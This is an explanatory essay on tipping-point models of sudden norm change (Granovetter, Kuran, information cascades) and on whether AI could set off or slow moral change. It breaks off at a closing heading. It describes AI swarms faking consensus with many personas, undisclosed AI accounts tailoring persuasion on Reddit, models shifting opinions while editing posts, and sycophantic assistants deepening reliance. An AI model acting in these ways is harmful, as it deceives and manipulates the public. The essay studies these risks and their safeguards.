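# Norm tipping points, hidden opinions and cascades: could AI set off sudden moral change?

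## Norms, hidden opinions and three models of sudden change

Moral opinion often changes slowly for decades and then quickly, partly because people watch one another. Someone who doubts a custom may go along with it until others drop it, and because the others are waiting too, the custom can last after much of its support has gone. Once a few people break with it, the rest may follow quickly. Sociologists and economists have modelled this kind of change since the 1970s. They use the term "tipping point" for the share of adopters beyond which a change spreads without further pushing.

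AI systems may influence moral opinion, because people ask chatbots moral questions and algorithms choose much of what people see of one another's views. Developers also try to align AI systems with human values, which requires finding out what people value and training the systems accordingly. Together these can form a loop in which an AI system shifts opinion, developers measure the shifted opinion, and they train the next system to serve it. Could AI start a sudden shift that people go along with without ever having thought it through, and could developers then build that shift into AI?

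Whether AI could set off sudden moral change depends on what makes opinion shift suddenly, whether AI systems can provide that trigger, and how developers interpret public opinion while it is changing. AI might also slow moral change or make little difference to it. Three models of sudden change, published between 1978 and 1992, describe different mechanisms and imply different things about how much a sudden shift reveals of what people think.

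### Terms

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that people follow because they think enough others follow it and expect them to. Someone who leaves meat off the menu because the guests would talk is following a norm, but someone who would refuse meat even alone on an island is not. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, attributes the persistence of norms to sanctions, which can be anything from imprisonment to a frown or gossip. It also argues that norms are largely arbitrary in content and can change rapidly. People act on the perceived norm, which is what they believe others do or approve of, whether or not they are right.

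People misjudge what others think because others do not always show it. A private preference is what a person wants or believes, and a public preference is what that person shows to others. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for misrepresenting one's private preference because of social pressure. In *Preference Falsification*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2025) describes a friend who asked a senator why he had voted against her confirmation to a government job. The senator wrote back that more people had supported her than had voted for her.

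When many people do this at once, the group can fall into pluralistic ignorance, in which most people misjudge what most others privately think. The psychologist Floyd Allport described the condition in 1924, and Richard Schanck gave it its present name in 1932, according to a note in Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), an essay on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019), Sunstein gives the example of a former Nazi named Karl. Asked about opposition under Hitler, Karl replied, "How would anybody know?" What a man said depended on where he was and whom he was talking to, and the listener still had to guess why he said it.

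An alignment target is the set of values, preferences or rules that developers train an AI system to serve. A considered change is a change of view that the person would still endorse after hearing the other side and learning how the change came about. Speed does not determine whether a change is considered, since a person may reverse a lifelong opinion after a week of hard thought, or drift into a new one over thirty years without ever examining it.

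### Granovetter's thresholds

The simplest of the three models describes only conduct, not opinion. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, considered choices between two options, where how good or bad each option is for a person depends on how many other people choose it. In his running example, a riot, the police are less likely to arrest any one person as the crowd grows, so joining becomes less risky. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of others who must act before that person does. A radical has a low threshold and a respectable citizen has a high one. Someone with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter calls an instigator, will riot alone.

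Suppose 100 people are in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, which makes two rioters, enough for the person with threshold 2 to join. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

Now suppose the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, who will join only after two others have. The instigator still breaks the window, but nobody in the square will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same. He concluded that it is risky to infer what a crowd's members want from what the crowd does.

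A group's average threshold does not reliably predict how far adoption will spread either. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) compares two groups of ten, both with a mean threshold of 4.5. In one, the thresholds run from 0 to 9 and everybody adopts. In the other, five people have threshold 0 and five have threshold 9, and adoption stops for good at five. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) describe a group whose members are all eager to act, but nobody ever does because none of them will go first. Granovetter's original crowd is far less keen on average, yet everyone in it ends up joining.

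The general rule fits in one line. Let F(r) be the share of people whose thresholds are at or below r. If a share r(t) is taking part at one moment, then at the next moment

r(t+1) = F(r(t)),

because exactly those people now see enough others. The process comes to rest where F(r) = r. If 30 per cent are taking part and 40 per cent have thresholds of 30 or lower, participation grows. If only 20 per cent have thresholds that low, then 30 per cent cannot sustain itself, and where people are free to drop out, participation sinks back. Many distributions have a level that separates these two cases, and that level is the tipping point. A group can also get past it with the help of a committed minority, meaning people who keep to one option whatever others do. Experimenters have tried to measure in the laboratory how large such a minority has to be.

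Granovetter also found a jump when he replaced the uniform crowd's artificial, evenly spaced thresholds with a bell curve, again for 100 people and with a mean threshold of 25. According to *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019), the standard deviation has to reach 12.2 before a single instigator can start a riot that everyone else joins. Slightly below that, the riot stalls at a handful of people. In this model, a population can become ready to tip when its opinions grow more varied, even if the average stays the same.

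*From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026), a review of tipping research across disciplines, still presents Granovetter's threshold model as the formal foundation for explaining abrupt changes in technology use and in norms. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) solves the case of a single instigator exactly and examines the points where a small change in thresholds produces a very different result.

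The threshold model is much less useful for prediction. Nobody can look up a person's threshold, and according to the 2019 paper on the model's microfoundations, researchers usually assume that thresholds follow a bell curve because they have nothing better. Under that assumption, and with few instigators, the model tends to predict that either nobody acts or everybody does. Its basic form also assumes that everyone can see everyone else, whereas real people see their neighbours, their colleagues and whatever a feed shows them.

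For moral opinion, the main gap in Granovetter's model is that it takes preferences as given, as he said openly, and explains only how they add up. His crowd can go from quiet to rioting without anyone changing their mind about rioting. A developer who inferred the crowd's values from its behaviour would get a different alignment target on the quiet evening than on the evening of the riot.

### Kuran's hidden preferences

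Kuran's model includes what people think privately as well as what they do in public. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) starts from the puzzle that revolutions surprise almost everyone but look inevitable afterwards. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA concluded in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. At the start of 1917, Lenin said in Switzerland that he did not expect his generation to live to see the revolution in Russia, which came within weeks. Kuran later added the Arab Spring, Brexit and the election of Donald Trump to this list of surprises in an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk.

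His explanation is that people who come to dislike a government hide it while the opposition looks weak. In the 1989 model, each person has a private preference somewhere between the government's programme and the opposition's, and has to back one of the two in public. The choice depends partly on reputation, because each side rewards its supporters, and rewards them more when it has more of them. It also depends on integrity, because people find it unpleasant to profess something they don't believe, and more unpleasant the further it is from what they do believe. They don't consider whether they could change the outcome, because one person's voice is too small to matter. A person switches sides when the loss of reputation from speaking out matters less to them than the discomfort of staying quiet. That loss depends on how many others are expected to speak out, so each person again has a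 threshold.

As the Shah's fall became likely, his supporters did not all desert him at once, and some stood by him at great risk even after he had gone. A pure bandwagon model would miss this, but Kuran's account explains it by the strain of hiding one's real views. On his account, those who stayed loyal were the people who privately preferred the Shah most, so pretending otherwise was hardest for them.

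*Now out of Never* contains the best-known illustration, a society of ten people in which lowering one threshold from 20 to 10 per cent turns one open dissenter into nine. Suppose the thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The person at 0 dissents, but nobody else will join when only 10 per cent are dissenting. Then one of the two people at 20 has a bad day at a government office, and their threshold drops to 10. That person joins, making 20 per cent. The other person at 20 follows, making 30, and the rest join in turn until only the loyalist at 100 is left. Had the third person's threshold been 30 instead of 20, the same bad day would have produced two dissenters and no revolution. No one outside could have told these societies apart beforehand, and East Germans in 1989 had much the same difficulty judging their own.

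The earlier article shows how such a situation builds up unseen. Kuran starts with a society in which silence is the only stable state. Then private opinion moves towards the opposition. Silence remains stable, but a second stable state appears with 80 per cent in open opposition, and the tipping point between the two is at 50 per cent. Next the opposition gets better at rewarding its supporters, perhaps with money from abroad. The tipping point falls to 20 per cent and the second stable state rises to 100. Kuran measures the society's potential for sudden change as the size of the possible shift minus the push needed to start it. This figure rises from 0 to 0.3 to 0.8 over the three stages, while the number of open dissenters stays at zero.

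He then shifts private opinion again, until a fifth of the population sides entirely with the opposition. Still nobody speaks out, and the only effect is that the tipping point falls from 20 per cent to 15.

A sudden shift of this kind has a better claim than a riot to reflect people's considered views, because many of them already held the new view and the cascade lets them say so. That claim weakens as the cascade continues, because people who join later privately lean more towards the old order and are moved more by the growing pressure to conform. If everyone ends up publicly supporting the new regime, those who still privately prefer the old one have begun to hide it. Kuran thought this was why revolutionary governments turn so quickly to repression and indoctrination, since their leaders remember how fast public support for the old regime collapsed. A survey taken the week after the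 shift would overstate support for the new regime, much as one taken the year before would have overstated support for the old one.

The theory's weakness is that it relies on hidden discontent, which observers by definition can't see. It can explain almost any surprising upheaval after the fact, and one can always attribute a regime's survival to too little hidden discontent. Kuran accepted part of this criticism and argued that such upheavals will keep surprising the world. His theory therefore depends on independent evidence that people hide their views, and of how much their private views differ from their public ones.

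### The information cascade

In Granovetter's square and under Kuran's regime, how many others act affects what each person stands to gain or lose by acting. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a model in which nobody punishes dissenters or enjoys conforming. People still copy one another, because they treat others' choices as evidence about which choice is right. An information cascade is a run of people copying earlier choices and setting aside their own information.

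People in a line decide one after another whether to adopt a practice that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person receives a private signal about which it is, and the signal is correct with probability p, which is greater than 0.5 but less than 1. Each person also sees all the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

The first person has only their own signal and follows it. The second can therefore infer the first person's signal from their choice. If the second person's signal agrees with it, they make the same choice. If the signals conflict, a coin toss decides. If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third follows their own signal. If both adopted, the third will adopt even with a signal against it, because the first adoption certainly reflects a favourable signal and the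 second probably does. The fourth person sees three adoptions but knows that the third would have adopted whatever their signal, and so learns nothing from that choice. This leaves the fourth, and everyone after, in the same position as the third.

Suppose the practice is in fact good. The chance that the first two people both adopt is p² + p(1−p)/2, or p(1+p)/2. The chance that both reject, which sets off a cascade in the wrong direction, is (1−p)(2−p)/2. With probability p(1−p) they split, and the next pair begins again from nothing. At p = 0.6 these come to 48, 28 and 24 per cent. Repeating until some pair agrees gives the eventual chance of a wrong cascade:

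(1−p)(2−p) / [2(1−p+p²)].

At p = 0.6, the chance of a wrong cascade is about 37 per cent. It falls to 19 per cent at p = 0.75 and to 6 per cent at p = 0.9. If 101 people with signals of accuracy 0.6 instead voted without seeing one another's votes, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. People deciding in sequence have the same information but leave nearly all of it unused. Cascades also form quickly, since even with signals barely better than chance, the probability that ten people have not yet fallen into one is below 0.1 per cent.

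Such cascades break easily because the crowd's information stops growing after the second or third person. At p = 0.6, someone who sees two matching choices can be about 63 per cent confident that the choice is right, and the figure is the same after three million. Someone whose own signal points the other way is only about 53 per cent confident but still goes along. If a public report then contradicts the crowd, and such reports are right even slightly more than 53 per cent of the time, that person goes back to relying on their own signal and the cascade ends. Bikhchandani and his co-authors prove more generally that public news weaker than a single person's private signal can end a long-standing cascade.

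When sanctions hold a norm in place, each new adherent makes it more stable, and a small shock matters only if the society is close to its tipping point. Information cascades, by contrast, always leave people close to the point where a small shock would change their behaviour. As a rough test for real cases, a shift that new information quickly undoes looks like an information cascade, while one that becomes harder to reverse as it spreads, with people starting to punish those who resist, looks like a norm that has tipped.

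The 1992 paper's examples do not pass the test equally well. A New Mexico village took up hybrid seed corn with three times the yield of the old variety, and the share of its 84 growers using it rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947. Two years later it was 3 per cent, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. The reversal was fast, but people who had eaten the corn might have given it up without any cascade. The paper also points to unmarried couples living together, which was a scandal in the 1950s and hardly noticed by the 1980s. That change lasted, which fits a tipped norm better.

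Real episodes probably involve both mechanisms. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a review written with Omer Tamuz, the three economists discuss Kuran's model alongside their own and observe that early protesters show others both how much discontent there is and how risky it is to voice it.

A harder objection to applying this model to morals is that it assumes one answer is correct and each person has some independent evidence about it. If moral questions have no right answers, as some people think, the signals aren't evidence of anything. But the mechanism only requires that people treat others' judgements as a guide, and many plainly do when an issue is new to them. The assumption of independence is more fragile. If thousands of people take their first impression of a new moral question from the same chatbot, their signals are copies of one signal, and the people in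 line have less information between them than in the 1992 model.

The loop between opinion and AI also looks most dangerous in information cascades. A wrong cascade is shallow and tends to correct if left alone. In the paper's simulations at p = 0.75, ten small public disclosures per thousand people raised the chance of the right outcome from 81 to 98 per cent. Developers who measured opinion during a wrong cascade would count each person who copied others as having made a separate judgement. An AI system trained on that count might then repeat the mistaken view to new people as if the whole crowd had reached it independently, which could make an otherwise passing error harder to correct.

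### Four things a persuader could change

A campaigner, government or AI system trying to set off a sudden change can try to change four things: people's private preferences, their thresholds for acting, the share of others they think are taking part, and what is common knowledge. Kuran's article covers versions of the first three, which are not equally powerful.

Most people who worry about persuasive machines are worried about changes to private preferences, such as a chatbot talking people out of a moral view one conversation at a time. Kuran found that a change in private preferences can help prepare for a shift but cannot start one by itself, as in the society where a fifth of the people were fully persuaded and nobody spoke up. Neither he nor Granovetter explains where preferences come from. Leibo and his colleagues object to models that take people's preferences as given. They argue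 that experience, company and culture continuously form preferences, so a change in public behaviour would eventually change private views too.

A person's threshold for speaking out depends on what they stand to lose or gain by it. Protection from dismissal lowers thresholds, as does a movement that offers its members friendship and standing, while stricter surveillance raises them. In Kuran's model, a fall in thresholds can both make a sudden shift possible and trigger it, which makes it the most powerful of the three factors in his model. Thresholds are not fully separate from private preferences, because a person who comes to hate a regime more will also take more risk to oppose it. It is still useful to distinguish changing what people believe from changing the consequences of saying it.

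The perceived share of others is the number each person uses to judge whether enough people have already joined. It can start a shift if the conditions for one are in place, and otherwise does nothing. In the society with a tipping point at 20 per cent, news that 25 per cent secretly oppose the government sends open opposition to 100 per cent, while the effect of news that 15 per cent do so fades away. In the model, the news does not have to be true. People act on the share they expect, so a false report of a share above the tipping point makes itself true. A dynamic norm message, which tells people that a growing number of others do or think something, influences the perceived share whether or not the message is honest. Synthetic consensus, a false impression of wide agreement made by coordinated artificial accounts, influences it by fraud. Fraud can also set off an information cascade,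 since two fake adopters at the head of the line are enough if they pass for real ones.

Common knowledge is what everyone knows, knows that everyone knows, and so on. Suppose Ann and Ben will each sign an open letter only if the other does, and a friend tells each of them privately that the other is willing. Ann does not know that Ben has been told about her. If he hasn't, he won't sign, and her name would be alone on the page. So she holds back, and Ben may do so for the same reason. If the friend had told them together, they could have signed. None of the three models lets common knowledge vary. Everyone in Granovetter's crowd sees the window break, Kuran gives everybody the same expectation, and everyone in the information cascade can watch the whole line.

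Outside the models, people's knowledge of what others have heard varies a great deal, even between media that carry the same message. People who watch a speech on the main evening news learn a fact and also learn that everyone else has just heard it. A chatbot could correctly tell ten million people, one at a time, that most of their neighbours agree with them, and each might still wait for someone else to act first because they wouldn't know that the others had been told.

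## The view that AI could set off moral cascades

AI accounts that post in public get around part of this problem, because people reading a public thread know that others are reading it too. The best-known argument that AI could start a cascade is about such accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) make it in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*. The 22 co-authors include network scientists, psychologists, AI researchers and the journalist Maria Ressa. They write mainly about politics and worry about norms shifting towards antidemocratic action, but the mechanism would work much the same way in a dispute about euthanasia or eating meat.

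They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. Older botnets mostly repeated one message, but a swarm could give one operator thousands of personas, each using the local slang and posting at its own rhythm. It could also test many versions of a message and spread those that work. "The danger isn't only false content — it's synthetic consensus," Schroeder said in the University of British Columbia's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026). Even if fact-checkers rebutted every claim the personas made, readers might still think that most people had changed their minds.

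### How one operator could tip a norm

People treat the views of many separate people as evidence of what is true and acceptable. One operator can now imitate many separate people, so readers raise their estimate of how many people hold a view. Readers with low thresholds for speaking up start to voice it under their own names. Their real posts add to the apparent support, and people with higher thresholds follow. Schroeder and colleagues explain the first half of this process but cover the second half in one sentence, which says that swarms "may tip norms into action or dampen conformity".

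Granovetter's second crowd, which stalled at a single rioter, shows how little fraud it might take to set off a cascade. If one convincing fake rioter is added, the two people who were each waiting for two others join in, and the riot spreads through the whole square. If the fake rioter then vanishes, the riot continues, because 100 real people are now taking part and none of them needs to see more than 99 others. Exposing a fake majority after a norm has tipped may therefore come too late to reverse the change. In an information cascade, by contrast, exposure would be the kind of public news that sends people back to their own judgement.

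A swarm could also get past two obstacles in the older models. The first is that people's thresholds are hidden, but an operator who can easily test messages can find out by trial who responds. In the *Science* article's scenario, agents run thousands of experiments an hour and work at the edges of social networks, where early mobilisation often begins. The second obstacle is that, in Kuran's model, a push fades if it falls short of the tipping point, but a swarm can keep pushing without a break.

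### What the evidence covers

*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people take into account whether sources are independent. In one experiment, 240 people read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, but all four optimistic articles cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, the group with four experts was 15 points more confident of improvement than the third group, and the group with one expert cited four times was 13 points more confident. The difference between those two groups was not statistically significant, although readers were good at recalling which experts they had seen. In a later experiment, the effect persisted even when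 people had just said that independent sources were more believable.

*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* describes two later experiments in a mock social media feed. When there were few claims, people again gave repeated and independent sources similar weight, but as the number of claims grew, they gave independent sources more weight. That helps readers who can tell when several voices share a source, but a swarm's operator hides this from them.

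The evidence that one operator can run many convincing accounts comes mostly from documented cases. Marcus, Schroeder and Kunst's *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy* cites a Russia-linked, AI-enhanced bot farm, with 968 accounts on X posing as Americans, that the US Department of Justice said it had disrupted in July 2024. University of Zurich researchers ran 34 undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum between November 2024 and March 2025, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of their comments. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments and tailored replies to users' inferred age, gender, ethnicity and politics, but they were arguing with individuals rather than faking a majority. In October 2026, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of the risks in Africa, still described swarms as "a plausible near-future escalation".

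In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) tested whether a few voices can sway a large audience. They showed about a million American Facebook users posts for a racial justice organisation, with either no comments or two comments from real users. Opposing comments raised engagement, while supportive ones had little effect. In a companion survey experiment, opposing comments made attitudes less progressive and cut donations to the organisation by 7.2 per cent. If that pattern holds for fake comments, an AI swarm might be better at making an established norm look contested than at making a new one look popular. Donati and Song's main explanation is that opposing comments stand out more, with learning about prevailing norms as another possible channel. The result therefore only partly supports the claim that people change their views according to how many others they think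 hold them.

When three AI agents unanimously opposed participants in Lee and Lee's *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants' opinions moved markedly on factual questions and less on questions of value. This is a further reason for caution about morals in particular.

The evidence on whether bots lead real people to speak up or fall silent comes from a simulation. In *Are social bots a real threat?* (2019), simulated people stop voicing a view when they think they are in the minority. Bots making up 2 to 4 per cent of a highly polarised network could be enough to tip the climate of opinion towards their side in two cases out of three. Without bots, each side came out on top half the time, according to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019), so the bots raised their side's chances only from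 50 to 66 per cent. They did so by silencing opponents. The simulation assumes that people respond to apparent majorities.

Schroeder and colleagues cite a 2018 laboratory experiment for the final step, in which the rest of the group switches. In that experiment, a committed minority of about 25 per cent overturned a group's convention. They do not test the whole chain, and they call the pathways to harm "conditional claims".

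Two of the harms they describe would also have opposing effects. A swarm might create the illusion of agreement across political divides, which a society-wide cascade would need. Or it might feed each community its own version of reality and keep the communities apart. That would be more likely to produce several local shifts in different directions, with each group mistaken about what the others think.

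### Cascades without a malicious operator

Some researchers worry that similar effects could occur without anyone intending them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, for instance towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different developers mostly shifted opinions in the same direction, perhaps because they were trained on much the same internet data.

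The researchers then modelled what happens when AI edits what people see of one another's views. Each person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At every step they mix their original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions their contacts appear to hold, with weight 1 − λ. The AI turns a contact's real opinion x into

f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν,

where ν is the position the AI treats as neutral and m, between 0 and 1, is how faithfully it passes opinions on. If everyone starts at the same opinion x₀ and has the same λ, opinion settles at

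[λx₀ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)ν] / [1 − (1 − λ)m].

Suppose people start at 0.5, the AI's neutral point is 0.8, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.2. One edit moves an opinion from 0.50 to 0.53, but once people have reacted to one another's edited posts, the population settles at about 0.59, a shift nearly three times as large.

This is a drift, since the equation has only one resting point and no tipping point. It could become a cascade only if it carried the apparent share of supporters past enough people's thresholds, though this is an inference. The direction of the drift also depends on how the AI is designed. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the "Explain this post" feature on X and found that the platform's AI model, Grok, gave supporting context more often to pro-life posts than to pro-choice ones. They traced the difference to a single guideline X had given the model.

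People who ask the same few assistants for advice could be influenced in similar ways without posting anything. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls this a possible "monoculture of advice" and notes that its effects are understudied. Filtering machine-written text out of training data won't make people's views independent again if machines have already influenced them. Shared assistants are also an unusual source of sudden change. If a new version answers a moral question differently, millions of people could get the new answer in the same week, and each might take their friends' agreement as confirmation.

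Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, place these concerns among three main ways AI could damage society's capacity to form accurate beliefs and reason well. The first is persuasion and manipulation, including unintended harms such as those from chatbots that flatter their users. The second is cognitive offloading, where people let AI do thinking they would once have done themselves. The third is feedback loops, among AI systems and between them and people, which narrow the range of ideas both draw on. Yang and colleagues say these loops already make ideas more alike and may later fragment them.

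They expect the three mechanisms to amplify one another. People who have stopped working through moral questions for themselves would be easier to persuade, and if their assistants all gave similar answers, they would meet fewer people who disagreed. They also think AI could help human reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. The mechanisms explain why a population might become easier to tip, but not, by themselves, why it would tip suddenly.

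### Why holders expect the change to be unreflective

People swayed by a synthetic consensus would change their minds because of who seemed to agree, not necessarily because they had heard a better argument. Schroeder and colleagues wrote in *Science* that citizens update their opinions "according to peer norms more than evidence". An earlier version read "not evidence", which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. A swarm that optimises for responses would also favour whatever wording gets a reaction, whether or not it gives people a reason to change their minds.

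The deception also makes it hard to call such a change well considered, because the operator of a swarm has to hide how it came about. Someone who dropped an old conviction because forty people in their parenting group seemed to have dropped it might well want it back after learning that one operator ran all forty accounts.

But this doesn't hold for everyone. The earlier version of the article describes tipping "latent norms", meaning norms that are already present but not visible, and Kuran's hidden dissenters would fit this description. A woman who has thought for years that a local custom is cruel, and finally says so because a fake crowd made it seem safe, was wrong about the crowd, but her view of the custom was her own. How unreflective a synthetic cascade would be therefore depends on how many people already held the new view privately.

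### Safeguards and the objection that fake majorities are old

Most of the safeguards that Schroeder and colleagues propose aim to make fake crowds harder to run. Platforms would continuously look for accounts whose behaviour is too coordinated to be chance, without judging whether their posts are true, and outsiders would audit this monitoring. Users could switch on "AI shields" that label or hide suspect posts. Researchers would release test swarms into simulated networks to find weaknesses in the detectors. Stronger proof that an account belongs to a person would make each fake persona more expensive. Schroeder and colleagues want verified users to be able to post anonymously, because real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. An independent "AI Influence Observatory" would publish verified incidents. Regulators could press platforms to comply by having those that refuse dropped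 from advertising markets or app stores.

They are more wary of using clearly labelled AI agents to post corrections in response to swarms. They call this perhaps the most perilous countermeasure, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. They also admit that detectors may struggle to tell a swarm from real grassroots campaigning, which often comes in bursts. A fast-growing moral movement could look suspicious for the same reason. Catching fake accounts also wouldn't help with the drift that Tsirtsis and colleagues describe, where the accounts are real and their owners chose to use the AI.

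Sceptics can fairly object that propagandists have long faked majorities with little effect. The strongest example in the *Science* article is the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter, in which 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The article's response is that human operators were expensive and slow to adapt, and that AI removes those limits. AI systems can also now persuade people better than expert humans can in one-to-one text conversation, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

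The reply gives a reason why past failures need not be repeated, but it doesn't show that swarms would succeed. Past campaigns probably didn't fail just because they had too few accounts. Marcus and colleagues cite an estimate that about a fifth of the accounts or posts in online conversations about major events were already automated. The argument depends on swarms being more believable and reaching people whom the 2016 operation missed, and cheaper labour doesn't guarantee either.

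Some recent evidence suggests that people resist influence from bots. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which human-looking and openly automated accounts gave Reddit users awards, most with a short message of praise. The awards did not make people more active, and awards from a bot with a message that they were given by lottery made them slightly less active. Oda and colleagues caution that users might not resist more sophisticated schemes that imitate human conversation, and a swarm would be such a scheme.

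## The view that AI will slow moral change

Unlike a swarm, a personal assistant doesn't need to pass for a crowd of other people. It can tailor its answers to what its user has already said, and so might keep the user's views where they were. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), who work at Google DeepMind, model this worry mathematically in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*. They forecast nearly the reverse of a cascade. If assistants serve the values their users held in the past, people will adapt more slowly to a changing society, and society itself may change more slowly too.

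This view starts from the premise that developers usually collect people's preferences once and train a system on that record, while people keep changing. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) makes the same criticism of how researchers evaluate chatbots. A user's goals can shift a good deal over months, but most methods for training and testing language models treat them as fixed.

### The lag

In the model each person has a position V, which stands for their values. The simulations use 60 dimensions, but one is enough to see how it works, for example how acceptable a person finds eating meat. The person's assistant holds an estimate of that position, M. The social environment E is the position that would serve people best under current conditions, given technology, the economy and what others expect of them. At each step the assistant's estimate moves part of the way towards the person's present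 values:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t).

Here λ is the learning rate. The previous section used the same letter for something else. At λ = 0.05, more than a third of the estimate still reflects values from over 20 steps ago.

The person's values change slightly at random and move towards the average of their contacts' values. Experience also pulls them towards E with strength w, and the assistant pulls them towards M with strength α. Tomašev and colleagues call α alignment strength, but say in a footnote that it could also be seen as a type of AI influence. AI influence is the better description, because an assistant with α = 0 in their model would still carry out every task faithfully.

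Now suppose everyone in a group is alike. Nobody's contacts pull them anywhere, the random wandering averages out, and two equations remain:

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M).

Let E move at a constant speed v. Once the system settles, V and M move at speed v too, each a fixed distance behind. For M to keep up, λ(V − M) must equal v, so V − M = v/λ. Putting that into the first equation gives v = −αv/λ + w(E − V), and therefore

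E − V = (v/w)(1 + α/λ).

The paper measures both positions as distances from E and derives the same expression for a user's lag, (α + λ)v/(λw). With v = 0.01, w = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, the lag is 0.1, or 10 steps, if the assistant has no influence (α = 0), and 0.3, or 30 steps, if α = 0.1. Doubling the learning rate λ would reduce the lag at α = 0.1 to 0.2.

This is a delay, and strictly speaking not a slowdown, because V still moves as fast as E. For AI to reduce the speed of change, E has to depend on what people think. Tomašev and colleagues add this in an extension, where institutions move towards the population's average values at a rate κ. If v is the speed that outside forces alone would produce, society now moves at

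v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)].

If κ is 0.05 and the other numbers stay the same, society moves at 67 per cent of that speed without the assistants' influence and at 40 per cent with it. The paper calls this "double stagnation". This part of the model most directly supports the forecast, but it depends on κ, which Tomašev and colleagues don't estimate from any real institution.

### The trust trap

People stop using an assistant that no longer suits them, which ought to limit the damage. In the model, the probability that someone relies on their assistant is exp(−γ(V − M)²), where γ is how much a mismatch between user and assistant puts the user off. This probability doesn't depend on how well either of them fits E.

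In the example above, V − M is 0.2 whatever the value of α. With the paper's default γ of 5, the user relies on the assistant 82 per cent of the time whether the lag is 0.1 or 0.3, so someone who has fallen three times as far behind gets no extra sign of it. Tomašev and colleagues call this the trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding part of the mismatch. If flattery hides half of the squared gap, reliance rises to 90 per cent.

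Some evidence from real people supports the trust part. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who talked to a sycophantic chatbot rated its competence 6 to 8 per cent higher, and its morality 6 to 9 per cent higher, than other participants rated a non-sycophantic one. But the equations leave out half of the trap, because the assistant's pull doesn't depend on how much the person uses it. In the model, someone who had given up on their assistant would feel the same pull as before.

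### Sudden shocks and adaptive alignment

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant, and moved E abruptly. People's utility falls as they get further from E. They measured how long the population took to regain 90 per cent of its earlier utility. Recovery time increased with α, and rose sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ below 0.1. In a smaller run with an extreme shock, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 stayed far from E and kept using its assistants heavily.

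The paper describes that second population as trapped, but it also proves that in the basic model the effects of any single shock die away. With the numbers from the lag example, a person takes about 23 steps to close nine tenths of the gap after one jump without the assistant's pull, and about 83 steps with it. "Lock-in" in this model therefore means a long delay, unless further shocks keep arriving.

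As a remedy, they propose adaptive alignment, in which α falls while the user is far from E and rises again once the user has caught up. In their simulation, a fixed α of 0.8 kept the user near the old values, while an adaptive α let the user move away from them. Lowering α alone was not enough, because M stayed near the old position and pulled the user back when α rose again. Raising the learning rate at the same time mostly solved this.

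An assistant cannot observe E, however, and the paper concedes that any real version would need stand-in signals. The obvious one is public opinion, but an assistant that relied on it would hold current norms less firmly whenever opinion seemed to be moving, including when a synthetic consensus was forming. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes another approach to changing norms, ProgressGym, a project that studies how historical moral data can guide future decisions.

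The model also assumes that people ought to move to E. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some shifts are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights protections, and that being anchored to the past could then protect people. For someone caught up in a fake majority, 60 extra steps might be enough time to find out that it was fake.

### Do chatbots mirror their users?

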